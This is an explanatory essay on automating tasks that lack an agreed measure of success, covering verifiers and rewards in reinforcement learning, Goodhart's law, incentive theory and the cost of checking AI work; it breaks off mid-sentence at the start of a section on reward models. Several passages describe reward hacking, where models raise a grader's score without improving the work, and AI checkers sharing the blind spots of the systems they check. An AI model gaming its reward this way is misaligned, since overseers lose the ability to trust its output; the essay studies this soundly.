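# Automating complex tasks that have no agreed measure of success

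## Tasks with and without an agreed measure of success

AI systems built on language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) have improved fastest at work that a test can score, such as mathematics problems with known answers and software that must pass a set of checks. Much professional work, and most management, has no such test. This makes it harder to train models to do the work, harder to evaluate the work, and harder for an organisation to hand it over.

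A *success metric* is a rule that turns a finished piece of work into a score that the people concerned accept. A task is *well-specified* if somebody has fixed its goal in advance and can check the result against a success metric. It is *ill-defined* if it lacks a reliable or agreed success metric, for whatever reason. (Theorists of problem-solving and planning drew similar lines long before language models existed.)

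### Two tasks from one company

When a company's customers pay their invoices by bank transfer, someone has to work out which invoices each transfer settles. The work is fiddly because customers mistype reference numbers, leave them out, or pay several invoices at once. But it has a right answer, and everyone in the accounts department would agree to score it by precision (the share of proposed matches that are right) and recall (the share of true matches that are found).

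A Polish firm that settles membership fees for sports clubs has to match transfers to club members. In *On the problem of entity matching*, Czekaj, Biegus and colleagues (2022) trained a program to reproduce matches that staff had already made by hand. They held precision at 99% and raised recall as far as they could, because staff spend much more time finding and fixing a wrong match than filling in a missing one. Recall rose from 78% with the basic model to over 90% with refinements, and in the firm's early use of the system, settlement took a quarter of the time it had before. The technology is now old, but a newer program would be scored the same way. Some checks on invoices don't need hand-made answers. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) checks data that software has extracted from invoices by testing whether net amount plus tax plus rounding equals the gross amount.

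Suppose the same company wants a plan to reorganise its customer support department. One draft sorts the staff into teams by product. Another sorts them by the size of the customers they serve, with the most experienced people on the biggest accounts. Both read well. The company picks one, and a year later customers wait less for an answer, two senior people have left, and a new version of the product has halved the number of complaints. The finance director and the support staff may well disagree about whether the plan was good, and neither can point to a rule that settles the matter.

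The company can measure minutes per call, cost per request and customer survey scores. Each of these is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what people want. A proxy can improve without people getting what they want, as when staff cut the average time per request by closing requests before solving the problem. So the company would probably rely instead on *holistic judgement*, in which a few experienced managers read the plan and give an overall verdict without a list of criteria.

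A well-specified task can still be hard. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can produce journal entries and a balance sheet from a bundle of invoices, bank statements and contracts. A program with a fixed ledger computes the right answer to the cent. The best of six models got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. The six include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash but none of the strongest models of 2026, so the figure is already somewhat dated. The task has an exact answer only because the designers first chose the accounting policies, tax treatment and list of accounts. Accountants can argue about such choices, but once somebody has made them, a program can do the scoring.

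Some parts of ordinary invoice work are also harder for a program to score. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build and improve AI *agents*, systems that carry out many steps with tools and little supervision. One of its tasks is to flag supplier invoices that a person should stop and review. Comparisons with the right answer make up 80% of the score. For the other 20%, an *AI judge*, a language model that grades another model's output, assesses whether the stated reason names the discrepancy in enough detail for a reviewer to act on it.

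### How a reward trains a model

The difference between these tasks matters more for AI than it used to because developers have changed how they train models. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training (learning from huge bodies of text). Since then, developers have shifted towards adding large amounts of reinforcement learning to pre-trained models, with dramatic gains in hard mathematics and software work.

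Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. It needs a *verifier*, which can be a test suite, a person or an AI model, to check whether an output is good. The verifier's judgement becomes a number, the *reward*, which the training procedure tries to increase. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the model writes several answers to a question and the verifier gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make answers like the ones that scored 1 more likely, and repeats the process with another question.

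The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one such run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At each step its model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, answered 32 questions 16 times each. For mathematics, a simple program compared the final answer with the known one. For programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. (The model also earned some reward for laying out its answer in the required format.) Each answer then received credit relative to the other answers to the same question:

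$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and std is the standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and we ignore the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25. Each right answer then gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the update shifts probability from the wrong answers to the right ones. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are all the same and the model learns nothing from the question. So even a perfect verifier helps only if the model sometimes produces a right answer.

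DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million graded answers. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 400 working years to grade those answers. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1, the more polished model that followed, at about $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying language model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

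The verifier also had to be hard to exploit. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to grade the mathematics with a neural network, because they had seen models exploit such graders during long training runs. This is called *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward without improving the work it is supposed to measure, or even while making that work worse. The researchers found it difficult to construct a reliable reward for writing, so for tasks of that kind they relied on human-made examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

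### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes from this sort of experience. He argues that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five properties that make a task verifiable, and the two tasks from the company differ greatly on these properties.

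| Wei's property | Matching payments to invoices | Reorganising customer support |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, apart from the odd disputed payment | No; finance, staff and customers may each prefer a different plan |
| Fast to verify: a check takes seconds | Yes, given records of past matches | No; effects take months or years to appear |
| Scalable to verify: many checks can run at once | Yes, thousands | No; the department can try one structure at a time |
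| Low noise: the check tracks quality closely | Mostly; past staff errors remain in the records | No; product changes and staff turnover blur the result |
| Continuous reward: solutions fall into a ranking | Yes, by averaging over many payments | Only by opinion, and opinions differ |

The middle column looks so good partly because people had already done the laborious work of making the task easy to check. Wei points out that preparing an answer key makes a competition problem much easier to check, and that preparing good test cases does the same for code. The Polish firm's answer key was more than two years of matches that its operators had made by hand. It's hard to see what an answer key for reorganisations would contain.

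The low-noise requirement may be less strict than the others. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that training is "robust to erroneous rewards". It measures error by disagreement with a more trusted verifier, which itself only approximates the truth, and its experiments do not separate harmful kinds of error from harmless ones. Random grading errors are presumably less of a problem than a consistent preference for longer answers.

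Despite its name, the law is a generalisation from experience, and Wei does not prove it. He argues that quick, informative checks let a network take many learning steps, each with a lot of signal. He also points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. This mechanism is plausible, and DeepSeek's run fits it. The track record is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Wei himself notes, a benchmark that is hard to check would struggle to become popular. The tasks on which the law could have failed therefore mostly never became benchmarks. The phrase "possible to solve" also makes the law harder to refute, because if AI fails at an easily checked task, a defender can always reply that the task was not solvable yet. The record does support the claim that AI tends to solve checkable tasks quickly, but it gives much less information about how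 slowly AI will solve the rest.

Andrej Karpathy's *Verifiability* (2025) explains the same idea by comparing it with the previous wave of automation. Karpathy argues that someone predicting in the 1980s which jobs computers would take over should have asked whether a person could *specify* the work by writing down the rule for doing it, as with typing and bookkeeping. With trained neural networks, the better question is whether someone can *verify* the work, because training will search for a program that does it. The model needs to practise, so it must be able to start afresh after each attempt and make a great many attempts, and an automatic process must be able to reward them.

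Some of the club payments can be matched to members by a simple rule, and others can't. The clubs ask payers to type a member number into the transfer. When the number is there, it is easy to find, and the basic model already recovered nearly all of these matches at 99% precision. When it is missing, the member has to be guessed from a misspelt surname and a parent's address, and nobody could write a full rule for that. The model could still learn one through training because the right answers were on file, and recall on those transfers rose from 49% to 83%.

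In Karpathy's account, strategic and creative work lags because neither route is open, so a model must learn it by imitation or by carrying over skill from checkable tasks. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) tries to map this across the US economy. It uses language models to rate nearly 18,000 job tasks on eight features, including how one could verify the result, how easily one could simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. Payroll and timekeeping clerks score 75 out of 100. By seniority, the average is highest in the middle ranks, at 43, and lowest for executives, at 34. The paper describes chief executives' work as having "subjective success criteria" and settings that are hard to simulate. The rating scheme assumes that verifiability makes training feasible, so the index can show which jobs the law would affect if it's true, but not whether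 it is.

AI can be useful for a task that has no agreed measure of success. A language model can draft a reorganisation plan today, and the draft may save a manager hours. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared the scores in their index with an earlier measure of whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations the two correlate at 0.91, largely because physical work scores low on both. Among tasks that involve no physical work, the correlation is only 0.38. The measures differ mostly on knowledge work and creative work, where a model saves time but its output is hard to verify. The lack of a metric becomes a problem when someone wants to train the model to do the job better, or wants to stop checking its work.

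### Five ways a metric can be missing

"Hard to verify" covers several different problems, and they respond very differently to money.

Some tasks have a good check that takes too much work to run often. A lawyer can look up every citation in a legal memo, but it may take an afternoon. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, gives this example and others, such as testing a tax return against each of the tax authority's rules, and predicts that language models will take over much of the checking. If he is right, checking will become less of an obstacle. Something like this may have happened in software. DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2025 that slow evaluations had kept them from applying large-scale reinforcement learning to software engineering, and that R1 was not much better at it than its predecessor. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* (2026) cites a model that had moved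 Bun, a large software project, to another programming language in a week. Much else changed in between, so easier checking can't explain all of the improvement. Still, the straightforward solution for such tasks is to put more resources into checking, so they will probably be automated sooner than the cases below.

Spending more money helps less when a task's outcome arrives late. The venture capital firm Founder Collective says that it may take ten years or more to learn whether an investment was right, and that even human investors struggle to learn from such slow feedback. Investors have some interest in believing that AI will be bad at investing, but the delay is real. Management decisions are also hard to judge because other causes affect the result. If complaints fall after a company reorganises its support teams, the cause could be the new team structure or a new version of the product.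 A larger budget could help separate these causes by letting the company reorganise half of its teams first and compare them with the other half. But the company would still have to wait until next year to count next year's resignations, and it would have only a handful of comparisons, far fewer than five million graded attempts.

Competent judges can also disagree about the same finished work, even in tasks close to bookkeeping. Tumpati and colleagues had finance professionals review records from their accounting test, with two independent reviewers for 25 of the records. *Inter-rater agreement*, how often two graders of the same work reach the same verdict, was 96% on whether the accounting entries were correct and 64% on how well the invented documents resembled real ones. When the researchers merged neighbouring answers such as "yes" and "mostly", agreement on both questions rose to 100%,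 so the reviewers had disagreed only about degree, not about whether a record was acceptable. Two partners in a consultancy may disagree more deeply about which of two strategy papers is better. Adding graders helps when they all apply the same standard with small errors, because the errors average out, but if they hold different standards, the average is a score that none of them endorses. Some designers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one task, each of which a grader marks as met or not met. This makes the standard explicit, but somebody still has to choose the criteria.

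The people affected by the reorganisation of the support department want different things. Customers want someone to answer at midnight, and support staff don't want to work then. The finance director wants a smaller wage bill, and the sales team wants its largest accounts served first. They could agree on every fact about what a plan would do and still rank the plans differently. Invoice work also involves a trade-off. Czekaj and colleagues treat a wrong match as the more serious error, while *AppSci-Bench*, whose screening job has a different purpose, treats a missed fault as the more serious one. In each of those cases, the people who live with the errors have much the same interests, so a designer can set the weights without objection. In the reorganisation, the parties disagree about the weights themselves, and more checking can't settle that. Someone with authority has to choose, or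 the parties have to bargain, and a new director may not keep the resulting metric.

Finally, the goal may take shape only during the work. A manager asks an analyst why customers are leaving. The first draft shows that most of those who left had never finished setting up the product, and the manager now wants a plan for a better setup process. A score fixed on the first day would have rewarded the wrong report. This differs from a goal that exists but is unwritten. In the *AppSci-Bench* invoice job, the builder is never given the rule for flagging an invoice, but the rule exists and the builder will learn it by asking the client good questions. The manager had no such rule to reveal. Paying for checks is wasteful at this stage because there is nothing yet to check against, but early drafts and conversations may be well worth paying for.

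These problems usually occur together, and the reorganisation plan has most of them. The LessWrong post *benchmarking real work* (2026) calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear or if it is hard to tell whether anyone has achieved it. The post argues that the evaluations people use to measure AI progress contain too few fuzzy tasks, while long software projects in real life contain many. If that's correct, rapid improvement on a benchmark is mainly evidence of progress on work that resembles matching invoices.

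## What theory says about goals that cannot be fully measured

Two papers from 1973 disagree about whether people can turn a task like the reorganisation plan into one like matching payments by putting enough work into specifying it.

### Problems that arrive without a test

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, took the optimistic side in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). The paper lists six features of a well-structured problem. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution and a mechanical procedure for applying it. The other five require, roughly, that the solver can represent the starting point, the goal, the possible moves and all the relevant knowledge, that this representation correctly predicts how the real world will respond, and that none of this takes an impractical amount of computation. Simon's criterion is close to a success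 metric, but it counts as one only if the people concerned also accept it.

Hardly any problem has all six features, and even chess does not. Every chess position has a best move in principle, but no program can search far enough to be sure of finding it. The program instead picks the move with the highest approximate score. That score is a proxy, so the move can still lose the game. Simon concludes that the problems people face become well-structured only as they are prepared for a solver. The Polish firm's two years of hand-made matches were this kind of preparation.

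Simon's main example is an architect designing a house. The architect starts with no criterion for a good design, and nobody could list all the options, which include geodesic domes, ice and camel hides. So the architect breaks the job up. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs utilities, and the utilities include heating. For the heating, the architect remembers or looks up a requirement that the client never mentioned, such as keeping the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and can check a heating system against it. Simon calls the problem well structured "in the small" and ill structured "in the large".

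Organisations do something similar. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. The Sea Lords set out the speed, range, guns and armour they wanted. Specialists in areas such as engines, ordnance, torpedoes and signals then each worked on a fairly definite piece. About fourteen departments helped settle the final details. Their requirements usually conflicted, so they held conferences to find the compromises that would do the least harm to the ship, and the Board approved the result.

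The company could treat its reorganisation the same way, checking whether a proposed rota covers every hour or whether the new salaries fit the budget. But Simon warns that solving one part can undo another, and that the designer may not notice. A finished design can pass every test someone remembered to run and still break a requirement it met a month earlier. Passed checks on the parts are therefore only moderate evidence that the whole is good.

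Simon saw no reason to think that AI would need fundamentally new methods for ill-structured problems. He thought the main thing missing was a very large memory from which a program could retrieve relevant knowledge as it worked, and modern language models arguably have one. Reed (2016), in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, revisited the claim using four decades of further research and broadly supported it, adding that the same principles apply differently as problems become less structured. But the claim is about finding solutions, and somebody would still have to judge which of a hundred reasonable house designs proposed by such a program is good.

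*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) argues that problems such as crime, poverty and where to put a motorway are "wicked", in contrast to the "tame" problems that science deals with. Nobody can give a definitive description of a wicked problem, because each description already favours some solutions over others. A pluralistic society has no undisputed public good to measure a plan against, and no objective definition of fairness. The consequences of a plan also keep spreading, so planners can never run a final test. Nor can they practise, because a motorway built through the wrong neighbourhood has already changed the lives of the people there. For the same reason, an AI could not learn to solve such problems by making millions of real attempts.

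The two papers agree more than their reputations suggest, since both hold that people work out what the problem is while solving it. They differ on what happens when requirements conflict. In the battleship case, the navy's Board ends the argument by approving a compromise. Rittel and Webber's residents either have no such board or don't accept its decision. A planner who makes the problem tame by writing down a formula for the best route is taking a side in their dispute.

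Simon therefore seems right about tasks where the goal takes shape during the work and one client has the final say, while Rittel and Webber seem right about tasks where the people affected want different things. The reorganisation of the support department falls between these cases, because the managing director can impose a metric, as the Board can, but support staff who object to it can resign.

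### Knowing the goal and knowing the causes

In his 1967 book *Organizations in Action*, James Thompson separated uncertainty about what an organisation wants from uncertainty about what causes what. Together, these determine what sort of test the organisation can apply to its own work. Nickols (2019), in *The Propositions of James D. Thompson*, ranks the book among the classics on organisations.

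If an organization knows both what it wants and what produces it, it can test for efficiency, meaning whether it could have got the same result with fewer resources. The accounts department can do this. If an organization knows what it wants but not what produces it, it can only check whether the result came about. A company that wants to halve the number of customers who leave can count them next year, but it can't tell whether another plan would have done better. If an organization doesn't know what it wants, or its members disagree, Thompson thought it would fall back on social tests, in which managers ask how they compare with similar firms or whether the people whose support they need seem satisfied.

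For AI, not knowing what causes success matters less than not knowing what success is. Reinforcement learning can partly make up for not knowing the causes, provided that each attempt uses few resources and results come quickly. DeepSeek's model, for example, learned to solve competition problems through training, without being given a method. But reinforcement learning still requires knowing what success is, because training works by increasing some measure of it.

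Social tests can also mislead, because they are easy to turn into numbers, such as approval ratings or a score for how closely a plan resembles what leading firms do. A model trained on such numbers would learn to produce plans that people approve of, and the organisation would know no more than before about whether the plans work.

### Paying for the part that shows

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the case where everyone agrees on what they want but can measure only part of it. In their multitask model, an employer hires a worker who divides effort between several tasks. The employer values all of them but can't watch the worker, and can measure the results of some tasks only imperfectly and of others not at all. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured results. The worker dislikes risk and gets tired, but will do a reasonable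 amount of work without any bonus.

Suppose a support worker has 10 hours to divide between measured work $m$, such as closing requests, and unmeasured work $u$, such as finding out why customers keep asking the same question. The value to the employer is $\sqrt{m \cdot u}$, so each kind of work is worth little without the other.

| Hours on measured work | Hours on unmeasured work | Value to the employer |
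|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A worker who earns a fixed wage and finds both kinds of work equally tiring has no reason to prefer either, and may as well split the day evenly, as the employer asks. If the employer adds a bonus for closed requests, every hour spent on anything else costs the worker money, so all 10 hours go into closing requests and the value falls to 0. A larger bonus might persuade the worker to stay for 14 hours, but the value would still be 0. Even if the worker puts in only 6 hours under the fixed wage, splitting them evenly produces a value of 3.

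This is why weak incentives can be best. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when unmeasured work is essential and the worker finds it interchangeable with measured work, the employer should pay no bonus. The result holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk. It may explain why so many employers pay salaries when they could pay for output.

Less extreme cases call for a smaller bonus. With one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus $\alpha$ per unit of measured work is

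$$\alpha = \frac{B_m - B_u \cdot \dfrac{C_{mu}}{C_{uu}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{mm} - \dfrac{C_{mu}^2}{C_{uu}}\right)}$$

Here $B_m$ and $B_u$ are what the employer gains from a little more measured and unmeasured work. The $C$ terms describe how quickly effort becomes tiring, and the ratio $C_{mu}/C_{uu}$ is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The worker's dislike of risk is $r$, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure. Suppose an extra hour of measured work is worth $50, an hour of unmeasured work is worth $40, and the worker drops half an hour of unmeasured work for each extra hour of measured work. The top line is then $50 − $20 = $30, so the employer should pay at most $30 for the extra hour of measured work, and less if the measure is noisy. If the worker drops a whole hour of unmeasured work instead, the employer should pay at most $10.

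Much depends on how the two kinds of work interact. If their value to the employer were $m + u$, 10 hours of closing requests would be worth 10, the same as any other split of the hours, and the bonus would do no harm. If doing one kind of work made the other easier, $C_{mu}$ would be negative and the employer should pay more than $50.

The more familiar version of this idea is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who noticed the pattern in monetary policy in 1975. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) quotes Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper also cites research on regulators who turn a broad goal into a specific test, such as a crash test with a dummy. In that research, firms without strong internal alignment overwhelmingly designed for the test. Goodhart's law describes a pattern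 without giving its size or cause. The multitask model supplies one possible cause, and it doesn't require anyone to cheat, since the support worker really did close those requests.

Part of this theory carries over well to training an AI. Reinforcement learning works like a job with a bonus and no wage. If the reward leaves out a quality, that quality can get worse, and nothing in the procedure corrects it. Experimenters have measured many cases of reward hacking that fit this description.

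But the worker's problem comes from a shortage of hours, and a model doesn't have 10 hours to divide up. Practice at the measured part of a job might make it better at the unmeasured part, as when a model that learns to write correct code also becomes better at explaining it. Then $C_{mu}$ would be negative, and Holmström and Milgrom's formula would favour strong incentives. Experiments are needed to find out which case applies. The part of the theory about wages and risk doesn't carry over either, since a model in training doesn't negotiate, worry about an unsteady income or leave for another employer.

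The remedy for a model is also different. A fixed wage works because the worker would do decent work anyway, but a model that gets the same reward for everything learns nothing from it. The model does keep what it learnt from human-made examples, so the closest equivalent to a weak incentive is probably a short training run. DeepSeek's decision to stop training on tasks such as writing after a few hundred steps looks a lot like this.

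### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The multitask model concerns how to motivate someone who is already doing the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu ask which work an organisation will hand to AI in the first place. They give every task two costs, one for having an AI do it and one for having a person verify the result. In the simpler version of their model, the costs for task $i$ are

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K} \qquad\qquad c_H(i) = \frac{w \cdot t_i}{S}$$

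The number $i$ runs from 0 for the easiest task to automate to 1 for the hardest, and $K$ combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. In the cost of checking, $w$ is the expert's wage, $t_i$ is the time until the truth about the result is known, and $S$ is the expert's experience. The time $t_i$ is milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment.

Catalini and colleagues multiply the wage by the whole waiting time, even though nobody pays an investor to watch a company for eight years. They reason that whoever approves the investment is responsible for it until the result is known. Experience reduces the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out. But experienced people also charge more, which may cancel out the saving. If an expert needs half the time but charges three times as much, checking becomes 50% more expensive.

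An organisation automates a task if $c_A$ is lower than the wage it would otherwise pay, and it can afford to check the result if $c_H$ is lower than a budget $B$. These two conditions give four regimes. The names in the table are from the paper, and the examples are only illustrations.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is not affordable |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a person | *Safe Industrial Zone*: matching payments to invoices | *Runaway Risk Zone*: drafting a reorganisation plan |
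| AI is not cheaper | *Human Artisan Zone*: repairing a boiler, which then works or doesn't | *Pure Tacit Zone*: settling a feud between two founders |

The paper's central quantity is the *measurability gap*, the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, AI can do 60 cheaply and people can afford to check 50, with 35 tasks in both groups. The gap is 10 tasks (60 − 50), but AI can do 25 tasks that people can't afford to check (60 − 35), and those are the worrying ones. The gap understates them because it also subtracts the 15 tasks that people can check but AI can't do. The paper acknowledges this but still uses the gap to measure pressure on the system, because it predicts that AI will become able to do nearly everything, at which point the gap will match the share of tasks that AI can do but people can't afford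 to check.

Catalini and colleagues expect the gap to widen. As computing power grows, $c_A$ falls for every task. Meanwhile $c_H$ may rise, because people gain experience by doing the kind of routine work that AI takes over. In the simple version, experience settles at

$$S^* = \frac{T_m + T_{sim}}{d}$$

where $T_m$ is time spent on routine work, $T_{sim}$ is time spent on deliberate practice, and $d$ is the rate at which experience goes out of date. If junior staff go from spending 60% of their time on routine work to spending 20% on it, and nothing replaces it, experience eventually falls to a third of its former level. Checking then costs three times as much at the same wage. The support department would feel this if AI answered all the simple requests and, ten years later, nobody was left who knew from experience what a good answer looked like.

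A firm can avoid the expense by having one AI check another. The paper warns that a checker built like the system it checks will tend to share its blind spots, so the measured cost of checking falls while the real error rate may not. It represents this by a penalty that it assumes is "much greater than 1", but the real penalty presumably varies a lot with the task and with how different the two systems are.

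The prediction of a widening gap also follows fairly directly from the assumptions that computing power lowers the cost of doing every task but not the cost of a human check. The prediction is in some tension with Wei's argument that AI learns fastest where checking is easy. If he's right, tasks that are expensive to check should also be hard to automate, and the Runaway Risk Zone should be small. The two views fit together if "cheap to automate" means that an AI can cheaply produce something that *scores* well, and the paper does define automatable tasks as those whose reward someone can cheaply measure. Tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone would then have a proxy for quality that is cheap to measure, while quality itself is expensive to measure. For example, a manager can judge in ten minutes whether a reorganisation plan reads well, but needs a year to judge the plan itself.

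### The choice for a single task

In an invented example, a company needs a piece of analysis that a person can do for $400 and an AI can do for $5. The AI's result is good 70% of the time. If someone checks the AI's work, they catch every bad result, and a person then redoes the work for $400. If nobody checks, each bad result costs the company $1,000.

With a check that costs $20, the expected cost is

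$$5 + 20 + 0.3 \times 400 = 145$$

This is much less than $400, and it is also less than the cost of using the AI without a check, which is

$$5 + 0.3 \times 1000 = 305$$

So the company should use the AI and check everything. If the check costs $350 instead, perhaps because an expert has to reconstruct most of the analysis, using the AI with a check costs $5 + $350 + $120 = $475, which is more than doing the work by hand. Using the AI without a check still costs $305, so the cheapest option is to send out unchecked work that is bad three times in ten. Catalini and colleagues call this situation the Runaway Risk Zone, and it can arise without anyone being reckless or ignorant.

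The company can work this out only because it knows the 70% and the $1,000. The table shows the expected cost of unchecked AI work for other values. Doing the work by hand still costs $400.

| Share of AI results that are good | A bad result costs $500 | A bad result costs $1,000 | A bad result costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $255 | $505 | $1,005 |
| 70% | $155 | $305 | $605 |
| 90% | $55 | $105 | $205 |

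When a bad result costs $1,000, unchecked AI work is better than doing the work by hand only if at least about 61% of results are good. When 70% are good, it is better only if a bad result costs less than about $1,317. A manager who thinks that the AI is right "more often than not" and that mistakes are "fairly expensive" can't tell from those estimates which option is better. The $350 check is almost never the best choice. It is best only when the AI is nearly always right and mistakes are very expensive, for example when 90% of results are good and a bad one costs $5,000.

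With the $20 check, the same uncertainty matters much less. At a 70% success rate, checking is better than not checking if a bad result costs more than about $467. If a bad result costs $1,000, checking is worth it unless the AI is right more than about 97% of the time. Each check also shows whether the AI was right, so after a few hundred tasks the company knows the AI's success rate on its own work fairly well and can decide whether to check less often.

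With the $350 check, collecting that record over a trial of 20 tasks would cost $7,000. If 14 of the results were good, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, which still includes the 61% on which the decision depends.

A trial also helps only if the checkers agree on what a good result is. Suppose the finance director would accept 85% of the AI's plans and the head of support would accept 50%. Unchecked AI work then costs $155 per plan by the finance director's standard and $505 by the head of support's. At $505, the company should do the work by hand. More trials won't make these figures converge, because neither person is wrong about the facts.

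If customers bear $800 of the $1,000 and the company bears $200, the company's own cost for unchecked work is $5 + $60 = $65. That is less than the $145 for using the AI with the $20 check, so the company will skip even a cheap check, although the total cost to everybody is still $305. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules and insurance, since a company that has to pay the full $1,000 has a reason to check. Liability rules and insurance work best where a court or an insurer can tell that a result was bad, so they help least with tasks that have no agreed metric.

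With an AI checker, the total cost also depends on how many bad results it catches. Suppose that the checker costs $1 per result, never rejects a good one and catches 90% of the bad ones. The total is then about $144, just below the cost with the perfect $20 check. If the checker instead shares the first system's blind spots and catches only 10% of the bad results, the total is $288. The checker's price is the same in both cases, so to find out which kind it had bought, the company would need to know which results were really bad.

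### Whether checking is easier than doing

These calculations take the effort needed to check work as given. Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, who research AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), disagree about how much effort that usually is. Christiano holds that checking work is generally easier than doing it, while Wentworth thinks this is false for much of what people care about. The question matters to them because one plan for making advanced AI safe is to have AI systems do much of the safety research and have people check the results.

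The everyday evidence seems to favour Christiano. Most people can tell whether a chair is comfortable, and few could build one. Wentworth replies that the intuition comes from a biased sample. In computer science, it comes from a class of problems called NP, such as finding the solution to a set of equations, where it is easy to check a proposed solution once somebody has it. Computer scientists widely believe that solving some of these problems is much harder than checking the answers. But NP contains, by definition, the problems whose answers are easy to check. So the lesson is only that *when checking is easy*, it's easier than doing. (Wei's record of AI successes has much the same weakness.)

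Wentworth's counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops. Any programmer can write one in a minute, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

Christiano's side replies that nobody has to judge every possible program. If a buyer can't tell whether a supplier's program stops, the buyer can send it back and ask for a clearer one, or for a proof that is easy to follow. In the delegation example, this works well when checks are cheap. If the company asks the AI to try again after each failure, and each attempt has an independent 70% chance of success, a good result costs $25 / 0.7, or about $36, on average. With the $350 check, the average is about $507, so sending work back doesn't solve the problem of expensive checks.

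Sending work back also changes what the buyer gets. Suppose the company rejects every reorganisation plan whose benefits it can't confirm within a month. It will get plans that shorten calls within weeks, and it will turn down a plan that would have kept two senior people from resigning next year. This is the multitask problem again, but the checking procedure now causes the distortion that the bonus caused before.

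How often a check fails also depends on who produces the work. A buyer who looks at randomly chosen programs will rarely find one that seems to stop but doesn't, but a supplier who gains from passing the buyer's check has a reason to look for such programs. Training an AI against a checker can have the same effect without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the checker accepts, including work it accepts by mistake.

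Security is a good test of the two positions. It is very hard to confirm that a large piece of software has no security flaws, but usually fairly easy to confirm a particular flaw that someone claims to have found. Christiano's side concludes that people can use AI systems to search for flaws in the work of other AI systems, and then check only the flaws they report. This seems right, and it would save a lot of checking, but it's hard to know when to stop searching. When the systems stop reporting flaws, either the software is safe or they have the same blind spots as the system that wrote it, and people can't easily tell which. It's also less clear what would count as a confirmed flaw in a reorganisation plan. A reviewer might say that the best people will leave, but the company can't confirm that in advance.

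Wentworth thinks the problem extends to ordinary shopping. He expects that if he properly researched the things in his house, he would find most of them worse than they should be in ways he never noticed. A desk and screen can put someone's neck at a bad angle for months before they connect the pain with the furniture. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers can't see. A defender of Christiano's view answers that checking can be hard and still be easier than doing. On this view, the owner of the bad desk would probably not have built a better one.

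That distinction is correct, but even when checking is easier than doing the work, using an AI may not save money. In the delegation example, a check costs $350 and the work costs $400 by hand, yet using the AI with a check costs more than doing the work by hand. Checked AI work saves money only if the check costs less than the AI's success rate times the cost of doing the work by hand, minus the price of the AI. In the example, that limit is $275.

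It also depends on how much harm an undetected fault does. A slightly bad chair does little, and a buyer can live with many of them. Wentworth is thinking about AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, where a single property that is both essential and hard to check would be enough to make delegation unsafe. Someone could reasonably agree with Christiano about office work and with Wentworth about such AI systems.

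The theories take as inputs what share of real work takes a lot of effort to check and how often AI output looks good but isn't. They also leave open whether training on the measurable part of a job helps or harms the rest, how often competent judges would give the same verdict, and how many mistakes two AI systems have in common. Researchers have to measure these things because more theoretical argument won't settle them. Some of the measurements need a trustworthy verdict on the tasks where one is hardest to get.

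## Training experiments that replace the metric with judges and rubrics

No test can score medical advice or a reorganisation plan, so developers have trained models first on human preferences, then on an AI judge's overall score, and then on a list of criteria that an AI judge marks one at a time. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show how much this training improves models, and how often they learn to score well without getting better at the task.

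### Preferences and overall scores

The oldest method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a *reward model*, a second network that gives every answer a number, until its numbers fit the choices people made. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

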